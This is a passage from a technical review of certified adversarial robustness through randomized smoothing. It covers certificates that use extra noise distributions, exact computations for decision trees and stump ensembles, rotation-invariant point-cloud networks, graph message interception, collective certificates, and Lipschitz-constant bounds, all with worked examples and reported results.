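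Li and colleagues found that training explains part of the shortfall. They had trained these networks with the generalized Gaussian noise, which raised p but made the networks less like the ball classifier. For the network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, adding p₂ roughly doubled the certified radius under the generalized noise. With either kind of training, the new method's certified accuracy was equal to or slightly below that of ordinary Gaussian smoothing with a well-trained network and the certificate from p alone. They expect training designed for their certificate to change this, but they did not develop any.

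### What exactness would take

In theory, extra measurements can close the gap completely. Li and colleagues prove that with two classes, one additional noise distribution is enough if it covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns c. Then p₂ = 1, and the region's probability under the original noise equals p, so no other region fits both values. In the ball example, this means setting T to 56.6σ, which gives a certificate of 11.6σ, the true radius. With K classes, the certifier needs K − 1 additional distributions.

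The certifier would already have to know the region to choose that distribution, and even then sampling would remove most of the gain. Suppose the certifier picks the right T, knows p exactly, and runs 50,000 copies under the second noise, all of which return c. At a failure probability of 0.0005, the certifier can conclude only that p₂ is at least 0.99985. In the worst case, the remaining 0.015 percent are wrong answers inside the ball, all on the attacker's side, and the certified radius falls from 11.6σ to about 3.5σ.

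Mohapatra and colleagues showed that all the derivatives at one point determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, but using this result has a similar difficulty. Adding up the derivatives to predict the probability of c at x + δ is equivalent to averaging the votes around x, each weighted by n_δ(z)/n(z). The weights average 1, but their squares average exp(‖δ‖²/σ²), which is 8,100 at a distance of 3σ and 8.9 million at 4σ. The number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this second average. Nearly all of the information comes from a few very rare copies. These figures are for a single δ, and a certificate has to cover every direction.

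Ettedgui and colleagues avoid both problems by using many local measurements. They divide the space around the input into small cubes and run the base classifier under uniform noise on each. The certifier counts a cube as class c if the classifier returns c throughout it, and as another class otherwise. This underestimates the region of c, but the error shrinks as the cubes get smaller. They prove that for any base classifier with a reasonably regular boundary, finitely many noise distributions are enough to bring the certificate as close to the exact one as desired. Unlike the result on derivatives, this result does not require Gaussian smoothing noise.

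The number of distributions grows exponentially with dimension. Cutting each side of the space in half gives eight cubes for a three-pixel image and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST digit. Even then, the cubes would be too large to give much information about the boundary.

Using a handful of noise distributions is more realistic, but the certifier still has to find a multiplier for each one. Ettedgui and colleagues describe this as a hard optimization problem, because every trial set of multipliers requires new estimates of high-dimensional integrals. They offer two simplifications. With n uniform distributions, the multipliers can produce at most 2ⁿ different worst-case regions, so the certifier can try them all when n is small. With Gaussian distributions centered on the input and smoothing noise that is the same in every direction, the worst-case region is symmetric around the direction of the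 attack. Whether a point belongs to the region then depends only on its distance along that direction and its distance perpendicular to it, so the certifier can estimate the integrals by sampling in two dimensions instead of thousands. Measuring the probabilities still requires running the base classifier on complete noisy images. Ettedgui and colleagues did not build a working certificate using these simplifications.

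They also show that a certifier who knows the shape of the boundary needs much less measurement. If the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, as in their analysis of curvature, only its angle is unknown. The probabilities of c under two uniform distributions determine the angle, and therefore the exact certificate, in any number of dimensions. If the certifier did not know that the boundary was a cone, the certificate would also have to hold for the many other classifiers with the same two probabilities. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that a few distributions might also suffice for networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces.

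## Using known structure of the base classifier

Knowing a base classifier's internal structure can rule out worst-case classifiers that no feasible number of queries could. A certifier who knows a small decision tree completely can compute its exact certificate. With a large neural network, the certifier may know only one useful property of the design, such as that rotating the input never changes the output. The certifier has to prove that this property holds exactly, because the certificate isn't valid without that proof.

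### Trees that use each feature once

A decision tree checks one feature of the input at each node, moves to the left or right child depending on its value, and returns the class stored at the leaf it reaches. Lee and colleagues study trees that take bits as input and use each bit at most once in the whole tree. The noise keeps each bit with probability a and flips it otherwise.

The certifier can calculate p for such a tree without sampling. Let P(i) be the probability that a noisy copy that has reached node i goes on to a leaf of class c. At a leaf, P is 1 or 0. At any other node,

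P(i) = a · P(usual child) + (1 − a) · P(other child),

where the usual child is the one that the clean input would go to. The certifier starts at the leaves and works upward, and the value at the top node is p. The recursion is valid because the noise on different bits is independent and no path checks the same bit twice.

If an attacker changes a bit, a and 1 − a trade places at the one node that checks it, and the rest of the tree stays the same. Lee and colleagues can therefore find the worst attack by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and combines the answers. Let W(i, r) be the lowest value of P(i) that an attacker can reach with at most r changes at or below node i. It is the smallest of the following values:

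a · W(usual child, s) + (1 − a) · W(other child, r − s), for s from 0 to r

(1 − a) · W(usual child, s) + a · W(other child, r − 1 − s), for s from 0 to r − 1.

In the first line, the attacker leaves the bit at node i unchanged and divides r changes between the two subtrees. In the second, the attacker changes that bit and divides the remaining r − 1 changes between the subtrees. The value at the top node is the exact worst case for r changes.

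Suppose the input is five bits, all equal to 1, and a = 0.75. The tree checks x1 first. If x1 is 1, it returns class A when x2 or x3 is 1. If x1 is 0, it returns A when x4 or x5 is 1. After noise, each pair contains a 1 with probability 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375, so p = 0.9375. Flipping one bit in a pair lowers this probability to 0.8125 for that pair, and flipping both lowers it to 0.4375. An attacker who can flip two bits does best to flip x2 and x3, because the tree checks that pair 75 percent of the time. The probability of A is then 0.75 × 0.4375 + 0.25 × 0.9375 = 0.5625. The table compares the exact values with the general bound, which is computed from p and a alone using Lee and colleagues' likelihood-ratio regions.

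| Changed bits | General bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8125 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

The general certificate has a radius of one bit, while the true radius is three. For two changed bits, one worst-case classifier returns A whenever x2 or x3 is 1, regardless of x1. It has the same p as the tree, but it uses the two changed bits on every noisy copy. The tree uses the other pair on a quarter of the copies, which keeps its probability of returning A above one half.

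The proof depends on the rule that each bit appears only once. Suppose the second pair were x2 and x5, so that the tree used x2 in both subtrees. Changing x2, x3 and x5 would then lower the probability of A to 0.4375. But the dynamic program would treat the two uses of x2 as separate bits and count changing both as two changes. For three changes it would still compute 0.531 and certify a radius of three, although the true radius would be two. The recursion for p would remain correct because no path checks x2 twice, so testing p against samples would not reveal the error.

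Lee and colleagues applied the method to Bace, a dataset of 1,513 molecules used to predict a yes-or-no biophysical property. They described each molecule by 1,024 bits, each recording whether the molecule contains a particular chemical substructure. After tuning, they used trees up to ten levels deep and noise that keeps each bit with probability 0.8. In this experiment, the exact worst-case probability exceeded the general bound by an average of 0.358 with one changed bit and 0.402 with two.

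These gaps are large, given that the most they could be with this noise is 0.6 for one or two changes. The general bound is never more than 0.6 below p, and the exact value cannot exceed p. The depth of the trees probably explains much of the gaps' size. Changing a bit affects only the noisy copies that reach the node where the tree checks it, and few copies reach any particular node near the bottom. However, Lee and colleagues averaged the gaps over the training molecules and compared probabilities, not certified accuracies, so we can't tell from the averages how many more molecules the exact certificate covers.

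They also compared the smoothed tree with an ordinary one. An attacker could always push the ordinary tree's score for a positive molecule to 0, or for a negative molecule to 1, by changing one well-chosen bit. The smoothed tree ranked positive molecules above negative ones more reliably than the ordinary tree under every attack they tried. The attacks on the smoothed tree were the exact worst case.

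### Exact probabilities for stump ensembles

Tree-based models usually combine many trees that share features, so Lee and colleagues' dynamic program does not apply to them. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) work with the simplest such models, ensembles of decision stumps. A decision stump is a tree with a single split that compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two numbers. The ensemble averages its stumps' outputs and returns class 1 if the average is above one half.

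Horváth and colleagues add up all the stumps that use the same feature, which gives a step function of that feature alone. If the noise on different features is independent, these sums are independent too, and the certifier can compute the distribution of their total one feature at a time. To keep the number of possible totals manageable, Horváth and colleagues round the stumps' outputs to a grid, typically of 100 steps. The rounded ensemble is then the base classifier, so rounding doesn't weaken the proof.

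For example, suppose an ensemble has three stumps on three different features, and each votes for or against class A. Under the noise, they vote for A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After the first two stumps, the number of votes for A is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. Adding the third stump gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes with probabilities 0.006, 0.092, 0.398 and 0.504. The ensemble predicts A if at least two stumps vote for it, so p is exactly 0.398 + 0.504 = 0.902.

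For numerical features, Horváth and colleagues then put p into the standard radius formula, which is σΦ⁻¹(p) for Gaussian noise. In the example this gives a radius of 1.29σ, but the shortest perturbation that changes this ensemble's smoothed prediction is about 1.52σ long. Computing p exactly removes the sampling error, but not the gap that comes from using a formula that must hold for the worst-case classifier. Horváth and colleagues write that their method computes "the true maximum certifiable radius", which is correct only in the sense that no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

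Removing sampling error still matters a great deal at large radii. Horváth and colleagues certified the same ensemble with and without it, on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 5 with σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, 100,000 samples | Certified accuracy, exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 1.0 | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 65.3% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 40.5% |
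| 3.0 | 0% | 12.3% |

Up to radius 1.5, the two methods barely differ. Beyond 1.9, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this σ, only the exact method certifies anything. The exact method raised the average certified radius by a third, from 1.627 to 2.161. With uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm, it raised the average only from 3.456 to 3.467. The ℓ1 radius is proportional to p − 1/2, so it barely changes when p goes from 0.9999 to 1, whereas the Gaussian radius keeps growing as p approaches 1.

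The exact method took less than a millisecond per image, but it requires careful arithmetic. A radius of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 needs a p that differs from 1 by about 1.3 in a trillion, and rounding errors have to stay well below that difference.

Horváth and colleagues also report much better results than an earlier method that certifies ordinary, unsmoothed stump ensembles. On MNIST images of 2 and 6, their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8 was 89.6 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the earlier method. Both the models and the proofs differ, so this comparison doesn't measure how tight either certificate is.

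For categorical features, such as a person's occupation, the method does find the exact worst case. Horváth and colleagues add no noise to these features and give each one its own stump, which assigns a number to every category. An attacker who may change r categorical features does the most damage by finding the worst category for each feature and then changing the r features with the largest effects. These effects add up, so the attack shifts the distribution of the ensemble's total by a known amount, and the certifier computes the new p from the shifted distribution.

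They tested this on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model used eight categorical and six numerical features. The table gives certified accuracy averaged over the two classes, because the higher-earning class is much smaller.

| Changed categorical features | No numerical change | ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% |
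| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% |

The figures in the middle column are exact, so the drop from 77.5 to 66.0 percent is a real loss of robustness. For each person in that drop, some change to one category makes the smoothed model wrong. The further drop from 66.0 to 53.9 percent may be partly due to a loose certificate, because the numerical part still uses the general formula.

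A certifier could reduce that slack by searching over numerical perturbations, since the same dynamic program gives the ensemble's probability at any perturbed input. Each evaluation takes little compute and has no sampling noise, which would make attacks on these models unusually reliable. But a certificate would have to cover every perturbation in the ball, which Horváth and colleagues do not attempt. Their method extends to single decision trees but not to arbitrary ensembles, because trees that share features do not have independent outputs.

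### Networks that ignore rotation and translation

Large neural networks are too complex for such exact computation, but their design can guarantee certain properties. For example, a laser scanner records an object as a list of points, called a point cloud. Moving or turning the object changes the coordinates of the points, so designers often build classifiers whose output cannot depend on position or orientation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses this invariance to certify robustness to more perturbations.

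They first prove that smoothing preserves the base classifier's invariance to rotation. Rotating a point cloud and then adding Gaussian noise gives the same distribution as adding the noise first and then rotating, because the noise is the same in every direction. Rotation doesn't change the base classifier's output, so the vote stays the same. Similar arguments cover shifts, reflections and changes in the order of the points. Smoothing does not always preserve invariance to size. If the base classifier's output doesn't depend on size, doubling the size of a cloud while σ stays fixed has the same effect as halving the noise, so the smoothed classifier's output can still depend on size.

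The simplest way to use invariance is to extend the ordinary certified ball. If some rotation or shift brings a perturbed cloud back into the ball, the smoothed classifier gives that cloud the certified label too. Schuchardt and Günnemann call this an orbit-based certificate, where an input's orbit is the set of all inputs that the allowed transformations can produce from it. For shifts, the certifier subtracts the average displacement of the points from each point's displacement and checks whether what remains is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, moving all 100 points of a cloud by 0.1 in the same direction is a perturbation of length 1, which the subtraction reduces to zero. For rotations, the certifier finds the rotation that brings the perturbed cloud closest to the original and measures the remaining distance.

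This method extends the ordinary certificate but still derives it from a worst-case classifier that need not be invariant. To get the best possible certificate, Schuchardt and Günnemann minimize only over invariant classifiers that have the measured p. Such a classifier gives the same answer on a whole orbit, so they choose one representative cloud from each orbit and apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the distribution of the representatives. For rotations, the worst-case classifier averages the likelihood of a noisy cloud over all rotations, once for noise around the clean input and once for noise around the perturbed one. It returns the winning class where the ratio of the clean average to the perturbed average is high enough.

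For shifts, the result is identical to the orbit-based certificate, so p and this invariance alone cannot give a better one. For rotations, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the restricted minimum is strictly higher whenever the perturbation is not a pure rotation and p is strictly between 0 and 1.

A cloud with a single point at the center of rotation shows where the improvement comes from. The ordinary worst-case classifier divides the plane with a straight line, but a rotation-invariant classifier's output depends only on the noisy point's distance from the center, so its worst-case decision region is a disk. With p = 0.8, replacing the half-plane with a disk raises the certified radius from 0.84σ to 1.46σ. Schuchardt and Günnemann found the same gain for clouds much smaller than the noise. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius against an attacker who enlarges the cloud rose from about 0.4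 to 0.73.

The gain disappears for real clouds because they are much larger than the noise. If the point lies many σ from the center, the noise reaches only a short piece of the disk's edge, which is almost straight. Values of σ that kept accuracy above 50 percent were small compared with the average cloud's ℓ2 length, which was 10.67 for handwritten digits and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional computer models in 40 categories. Schuchardt and Günnemann found no rotated cloud in their tests that only the tight certificate could cover.

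Both kinds of invariance-aware certificate were far better than the general one against attacks that include a rotation. The researchers perturbed point clouds by a length of 0.1, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, and certified them with σ = 0.1. At 2 degrees, the general certificate covered almost no clouds, while the coverage of the invariance-aware certificates hardly changed with the angle. The general certificate covered so few because turning a digit of average size by 2 degrees moves it by 0.37 in the ℓ2 norm, and the largest radius this certificate can give at this σ with 10,000 noisy copies is 0.32, even if the network gives every copy the same label.

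The certifier has to establish the invariance from the network's design. Training on rotated examples makes a network invariant to most rotations, but the proof requires invariance to all of them. Schuchardt and Günnemann modified existing point-cloud networks to center the cloud, find its main axes, run on every pose that those axes allow, and combine the outputs. The noise must also have the same σ in every direction, since otherwise rotating the cloud would change the vote. The theorems do not cover ordinary photographs, where rotating an image means recomputing its pixels.

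### Messages that never arrive

Many graph neural networks limit which parts of the input can affect a prediction. In each layer, every node updates its description using messages from its neighbors. After two layers, the prediction for a paper in a citation network depends only on that paper and on papers at most two links away. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) combines this property with noise that blocks messages. The noise deletes each link with one probability and masks each node with another, replacing all the node's features with a fixed placeholder. The attacker may rewrite every feature of a limited number of nodes.

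If no message from an attacked node reaches the target, the network computes the same prediction as before the attack. Call Δ the probability that at least one such message arrives. The attack can change the probability of any class by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if

top-class probability − Δ > runner-up probability + Δ.

In one experiment, Scholten and colleagues deleted links with probability 0.31 and masked nodes with probability 0.794. A message from a node two links away, with only one path to the target, arrives if both links survive and the node is unmasked, which has probability 0.69² × 0.206 = 0.098. The probability is 0.142 for a direct neighbor and 0.206 for the target node itself.

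A certificate that ignored the network's design would have to allow for a classifier that changes its answer whenever an attacked node is unmasked, even if no path connects that node to the target. With r attacked nodes, Δ would then be 1 − 0.794^r. Suppose the top class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, so the prediction is safe as long as Δ is below 0.425. A certificate that ignores the design can then cover two attacked nodes, since Δ is 0.37 for two and 0.50 for three. For the same smoothed model, a certificate that uses the design can cover five attacked nodes if they are two links from the target, since Δ is 0.40 for five and 0.46 for six.

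On larger graphs, the attacker's choice of nodes is unknown and paths may overlap. Scholten and colleagues prove that treating the paths as independent never underestimates Δ. The certifier can therefore compute a value for each node near the target and combine the r largest. The resulting certificate is valid but may be smaller than the best possible one.

The certificate also improves when the graph has fewer links. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, Scholten and colleagues removed some of the less important links, which reduced the total from 15,962 to 14,606. The certificates became significantly stronger, while accuracy on unattacked data stayed at 80 percent. A certificate that doesn't account for how messages travel would improve only through a change in p.

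Scholten and colleagues certified the test papers in Cora-ML in 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to prepare the graph, while an earlier smoothing method took up to 25 minutes. The earlier method used a million noisy copies, and theirs stopped improving after about 2,000. The methods protect against different attackers: the earlier one covers a few altered features in the whole graph, while theirs covers nodes with every feature altered. Their method is fast partly because the noise sets a maximum radius that no number of samples can raise. Even if p is 1, the prediction is safe only while Δ is below one half. With masking alone at a probability of 0.85, the maximum radius is four nodes.

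Before using this certificate, the certifier has to check that the network passes information only along links and has a known number of layers. A component that mixes information from the entire graph, such as an average over all nodes, would let an attacked node influence the target without a path between them. The certifier also needs to know the true links. The certificate is invalid if an attacker can add links, because this creates paths that the calculation of Δ missed, or if an attacker can influence which links the system removes beforehand.

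Changes that improve accuracy can weaken the guarantee. Scholten and colleagues tried a network with a shortcut that always feeds the target node's own unmasked features into its prediction. This improved accuracy and robustness against attacks from two links away, but the certificate no longer covered attacks on the target node itself. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) later added noise to randomly chosen nodes instead of masking them, which keeps more information for the classifier but uses no further knowledge of the network.

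### Many predictions from one input

A graph network usually labels all the nodes of a graph at once, so an attacker who wants to change many labels has to do so with a single altered graph. Certifying each node separately does not use this constraint, so a count of the nodes certified against r changes allows for an attacker who can make a different set of r changes for each node.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of predictions that survive one shared attack. Suppose the attacker can only alter node features. For each node n, an ordinary certificate, from smoothing or any other method, covers attacks that make fewer than u_n changes. Each node also has a receptive field, which is the set of nodes whose features can affect its prediction. If fewer than u_n changes fall inside the receptive field of n, its prediction stays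 the same, regardless of how many changes the attacker makes elsewhere.

To see why, suppose we undo every change outside the receptive field. The node's prediction stays the same, because it depends only on inputs inside the field. Fewer than u_n changes remain, so the node's own certificate covers them.

The collective certificate is then the solution of an allocation problem:

minimize the number of nodes n with fewer than u_n changes in their receptive field

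subject to a total of at most r changes.

Suppose a graph consists of three separate pairs of nodes, and each node's prediction is certified against one change in its pair but not two. With two changes in total, separate certificates cover none of the six nodes. But both changes must fall in the same pair to alter any prediction, so at least four predictions survive. Even with five changes, the attacker can alter predictions in at most two pairs, so at least two predictions survive.

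Finding the best allocation on a large graph requires integer programming, which can be slow. Schuchardt and colleagues speed it up by allowing the attacker to make fractional changes, which turns the problem into a linear program. This gives the attacker more options, so the bound can only become more conservative. The certifier can also restrict the attacker in realistic ways, such as limiting how many nodes the attacker controls, even if the certificates for single nodes have no such limit.

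On Citeseer, another citation network, the average number of certifiable feature changes rose from 7 to 351. The gain is in the guarantee on how many labels across the whole graph an attacker could alter. The certificate doesn't identify which predictions will survive, since the attacker chooses the targets. No single prediction becomes harder to attack, so an attacker who concentrates on one paper may still succeed with as few changes as before.

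The receptive fields must include everything that could affect a prediction under the allowed attacks. If the attacker can add links, a node that was far away may become a neighbor, so Schuchardt and colleagues take the union of all receptive fields that the attacker could create. Smoothing noise that adds links at random can also connect any two nodes, so the smoothed prediction may depend on the whole graph even though every noisy copy goes through a two-layer network.

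The collective certificate accepts any certificate for single nodes, so it can build on message interception. Scholten and colleagues expect large gains from the combination, because the attacked nodes cannot be direct neighbors of every target at once.

The same approach works for models that label every pixel of an image or every word of a document, provided that each label depends on a limited part of the input. When every output depends at least slightly on the entire input, strict receptive fields exclude no part of it. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) deals with this case by giving each output its own noise distribution. The noise for an output can be weaker in the parts of the input that matter most to it and stronger elsewhere, and its certificate then allows larger changes where the noise is stronger. This method generalizes the collective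 certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues, but unlike theirs, it requires a new smoothed classifier, and noisy copies drawn for one output cannot simply count as votes for another output with different noise.

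## Using the smoothness of the base classifier

A network's design can also limit how quickly its output changes, which rules out the half-space worst case. A half-space classifier switches abruptly from the winning class to another at its boundary. If the base classifier instead gives each class a score between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant L, a score can fall from 1 to 0 only over a distance of at least 1/L. With L = 4, this distance is 0.25, about twice the standard deviation of noise with σ = 0.12.

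The argument works only for scores, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1 however smooth the network is and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The certifier therefore averages the scores over the noisy copies, which gives a different smoothed classifier, and the average score of the winning class replaces p.

### A limit on the slope

*Lipschitz Thinking (2026)*, a review of ten years of work on networks with small Lipschitz constants, treats Gaussian smoothing itself as a Lipschitz constraint. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it can't fall to zero within the standard radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

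Delattre and colleagues prove a lower limit for base classifiers with a known L. At an input with average score p, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is at most

L [Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and s₀ solves

p = 1 − L ∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, with s running from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L.

The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p) divided by the largest value of this limit in a ball around the input.

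The proof finds the base classifier whose average score changes fastest. Only the score's profile along the attack direction matters, because averaging over all other directions leaves a one-dimensional function that is at least as smooth. Among profiles with average p, the average changes fastest for a ramp that is 0 up to s₀, rises at the maximum rate L, and stays at 1 from s₀ + 1/L onward. As L goes to infinity, the ramp becomes a step, which gives the half-space.

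The equation has one solution for s₀ because moving the ramp forward always lowers p. No direct formula for s₀ exists, so Delattre and colleagues find it numerically with Brent's method and use the standard radius if the method fails to converge.

For σ = 0.12, L = 4 and p = 0.7, the solution is s₀ = −0.199, so the ramp runs from 0.199 behind the input to 0.051 ahead of it. About 61.5 percent of the noise lands on the ramp, so the average score changes by 4 × 0.615 = 2.46 per unit of distance. Dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(0.7)) = 0.348 gives a slope of 7.08, compared with 1/σ = 8.33. The radius is therefore 0.524/7.08 = 0.074, while the standard radius is 0.063.

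If L = 4 holds everywhere, the certifier can get a slightly larger radius by using the ramp classifier along the whole attack. The slope limit applies at every input on the way, and the ramp classifier reaches it at each one, so no other classifier with the same p and L has a score that falls faster. By symmetry, the ramp's average score is one half when the input is at the ramp's midpoint, so the best possible radius from p and L is the distance to that midpoint, −s₀ − 1/(2L).

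| p | Standard radius | Radius from the slope at the input | Distance to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.063 | 0.074 (+18%) | 0.074 (+18%) |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.177 (+15%) | 0.180 (+17%) |
| 0.99 | 0.279 | 0.311 (+11%) | 0.322 (+16%) |
| 0.999 | 0.371 | 0.404 (+9%) | 0.423 (+14%) |

### Why the gain fades

A ramp is a step function blurred by uniform noise of width 1/L. Smoothing the ramp with Gaussian noise is therefore the same as smoothing the step with the sum of the Gaussian and uniform noise, so the smoothness of the base classifier acts as extra noise. This widens the total noise, and when p is close to one half, the radius grows in proportion.

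However, uniform noise has no tails, so it can add at most half its width, 1/(2L), to the radius. For L = 4, this limit is 0.125. The standard radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the relative gain shrinks toward zero, though slowly, as the table shows. The absolute gain is still growing at p = 0.999.

A large σ removes the gain much faster, because the Gaussian noise dominates the uniform part. With L = 4, the largest possible gain is 18 percent at σ = 0.12, 4 percent at σ = 0.25 and 1 percent at σ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues likewise find that their radii converge to the standard radii for large p or large σ, and conclude that smoothness matters most where the classifier is unsure.

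### The LiResNet experiment

Delattre and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to test how much of the gap could be explained by smoothness. They trained LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, on images with noise of σ = 0.5, then smoothed it with σ = 0.12 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. They plotted certified accuracy from the standard two-class radius, the accuracy implied by their own radius, and accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The curve from their radius was closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard curve was.

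The new curve is not a certified accuracy because L is unproven. The researchers estimated L by gradient ascent, which searches near an image for the place where the output changes fastest. The search can miss a steeper place, so it gives only a lower limit on the true constant, and a proof requires an upper limit. If L is too small, the computed radius is too large. If the base classifier in the example were a step, the smoothed prediction would change at 0.063, inside the claimed radius of 0.074. Delattre and colleagues therefore write that local estimates "cannot be directly used for certification". They also evaluated the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) only at the image instead of throughout a ball, but the unproven L is the more serious problem.

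They caution that the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly and that stronger attacks than PGD exist, so the accuracy under attack probably overstates the true robustness slightly. Both the attack curve and the new curve may therefore be too high, so their closeness is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment makes it plausible that smoothness accounts for part of the gap, but does not establish how much.

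### Estimates and proven bounds

The usual proven bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Delattre and colleagues compared this product with estimates they obtained by gradient ascent within a distance of 0.15 of an input.

| Network | Training noise σ | Local estimate | Product of layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 |
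| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |

Training on noisy images made both networks much smoother by the local estimate. The product bound for ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer network, reflects none of this change.

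The product is so large because it is computed as if every layer stretched the same change as much as it can. In practice, the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, and the error compounds with depth. Delattre and colleagues built a purely linear network of 110 layers with random starting weights. Its true constant was practically zero, while the product was about 260,000.

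For ResNet-110, the proven bound is useless in a smoothing certificate, because the gain can't exceed 1/(2L), which is less than a billionth here. LiResNet's designers kept the product of its layer constants small. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the certifier could raise small radii by up to 8 percent, compared with 13 percent if the estimate of 4.8 were a true bound. A strict proof would have to add a margin for error, because Delattre and colleagues compute the layer constants by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below.

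Even a proven local constant would not be enough if it covered only a small ball, because the theorem requires L to hold wherever the noise moves the input. Noise with σ = 0.12 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7, far beyond the radius of 0.15 that the researchers searched.

### A proven constant on a small network

A valid certificate of this kind already existed for a network with a proven constant. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the average score itself changes by at most

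L · erf(1/(2√2 Lσ))

per unit of distance, where erf is the error function. This is the slope of the average score at the midpoint of the ramp, where it is steepest. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12 it is 2.81. Using L alone the limit would be 4, and using smoothing alone it would be 1/(σ√(2π)) = 3.32.

The combination helps most when those two separate limits are equal, which happens at σ = 1/(L√(2π)), or about 0.1 for L = 4. It then lowers the limit by 21 percent and raises the radius by about 26 percent.

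This bound uses one slope for every value of p, so the radius grows only in proportion to p − 1/2. At p = 0.7 the radius is 0.071, which is better than the standard 0.063, but at p = 0.99 it is 0.174, compared with the standard 0.279. The 2025 theorem avoids this loss by letting the slope depend on p.

The 2023 experiment used a small CIFAR-10 network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. The researchers certified its robustness in three ways, two of which used smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

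| ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz constant alone | Smoothing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.25 | 27.2% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| 0.42 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 0% | 13.5% |

These are real certificates because the constant comes from the network's design. But the column for smoothing alone uses a radius proportional to the margin between the top two average scores, not the usual formula with Φ⁻¹, so the gain of 11 points at radius 0.25 doesn't measure the improvement over a standard Gaussian certificate. The network without smoothing was also a different classifier from the smoothed one. Certifying it took 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 0.9 seconds for the smoothed classifier.

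A small Lipschitz constant also reduces sampling error. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of the scores across noisy copies is at most σ²L². When the scores vary little, the certifier can use the empirical Bernstein inequality, a confidence bound that narrows as the observed variance falls. The researchers therefore developed a second method, which chooses how to turn the network's raw outputs into scores. Nearly all-or-nothing scores give a larger margin between classes than softer scores but vary more from copy to copy. The method tries many settings on a first batch of noisy copies, picks the one with the largest radius, and certifies with a fresh batch.

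On a pretrained system that combined a diffusion model with an image classifier, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 29.9 to 32.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6 to 53.9 percent on ImageNet. It works on large networks because it needs no proven L. The radius is the standard one for two classes, so the improvement comes from a different choice of scores and tighter estimates, not from ruling out the half-space. The 2025 paper's method for dividing α among classes is a separate way to reduce sampling error.

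### Diffusion classifiers

Some classifiers, such as diffusion classifiers, have a provable Lipschitz constant even though they contain a large ordinary network. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to restore it once for each possible class, giving the model the class name each time. It gives the highest score to the class whose restorations are closest to the original image on average over many noise levels.

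Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, prove that each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most

(1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√d) · average of w_t/σ_t,

where d is the number of values in the image, σ_t is the noise at level t, and w_t is the weight that the classifier gives that level. The network's weights don't appear. The proof requires only that the restored pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which the designer can ensure by clipping them. Because the classifier averages over Gaussian noise, the slope of its output depends on how the noise distribution shifts with the input, which is known exactly. Gaussian smoothing limits the slope of any base classifier for the same reason.

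The bound hardly depends on image size. For a CIFAR-10 image, the size-dependent term 2/√d is 0.04, while √(2/π) is 0.80. But the resulting radii are small. The certifier divides the difference between the top two probabilities by twice the constant, so the radius is at most 0.39, and it averaged 0.156 in the researchers' tests.

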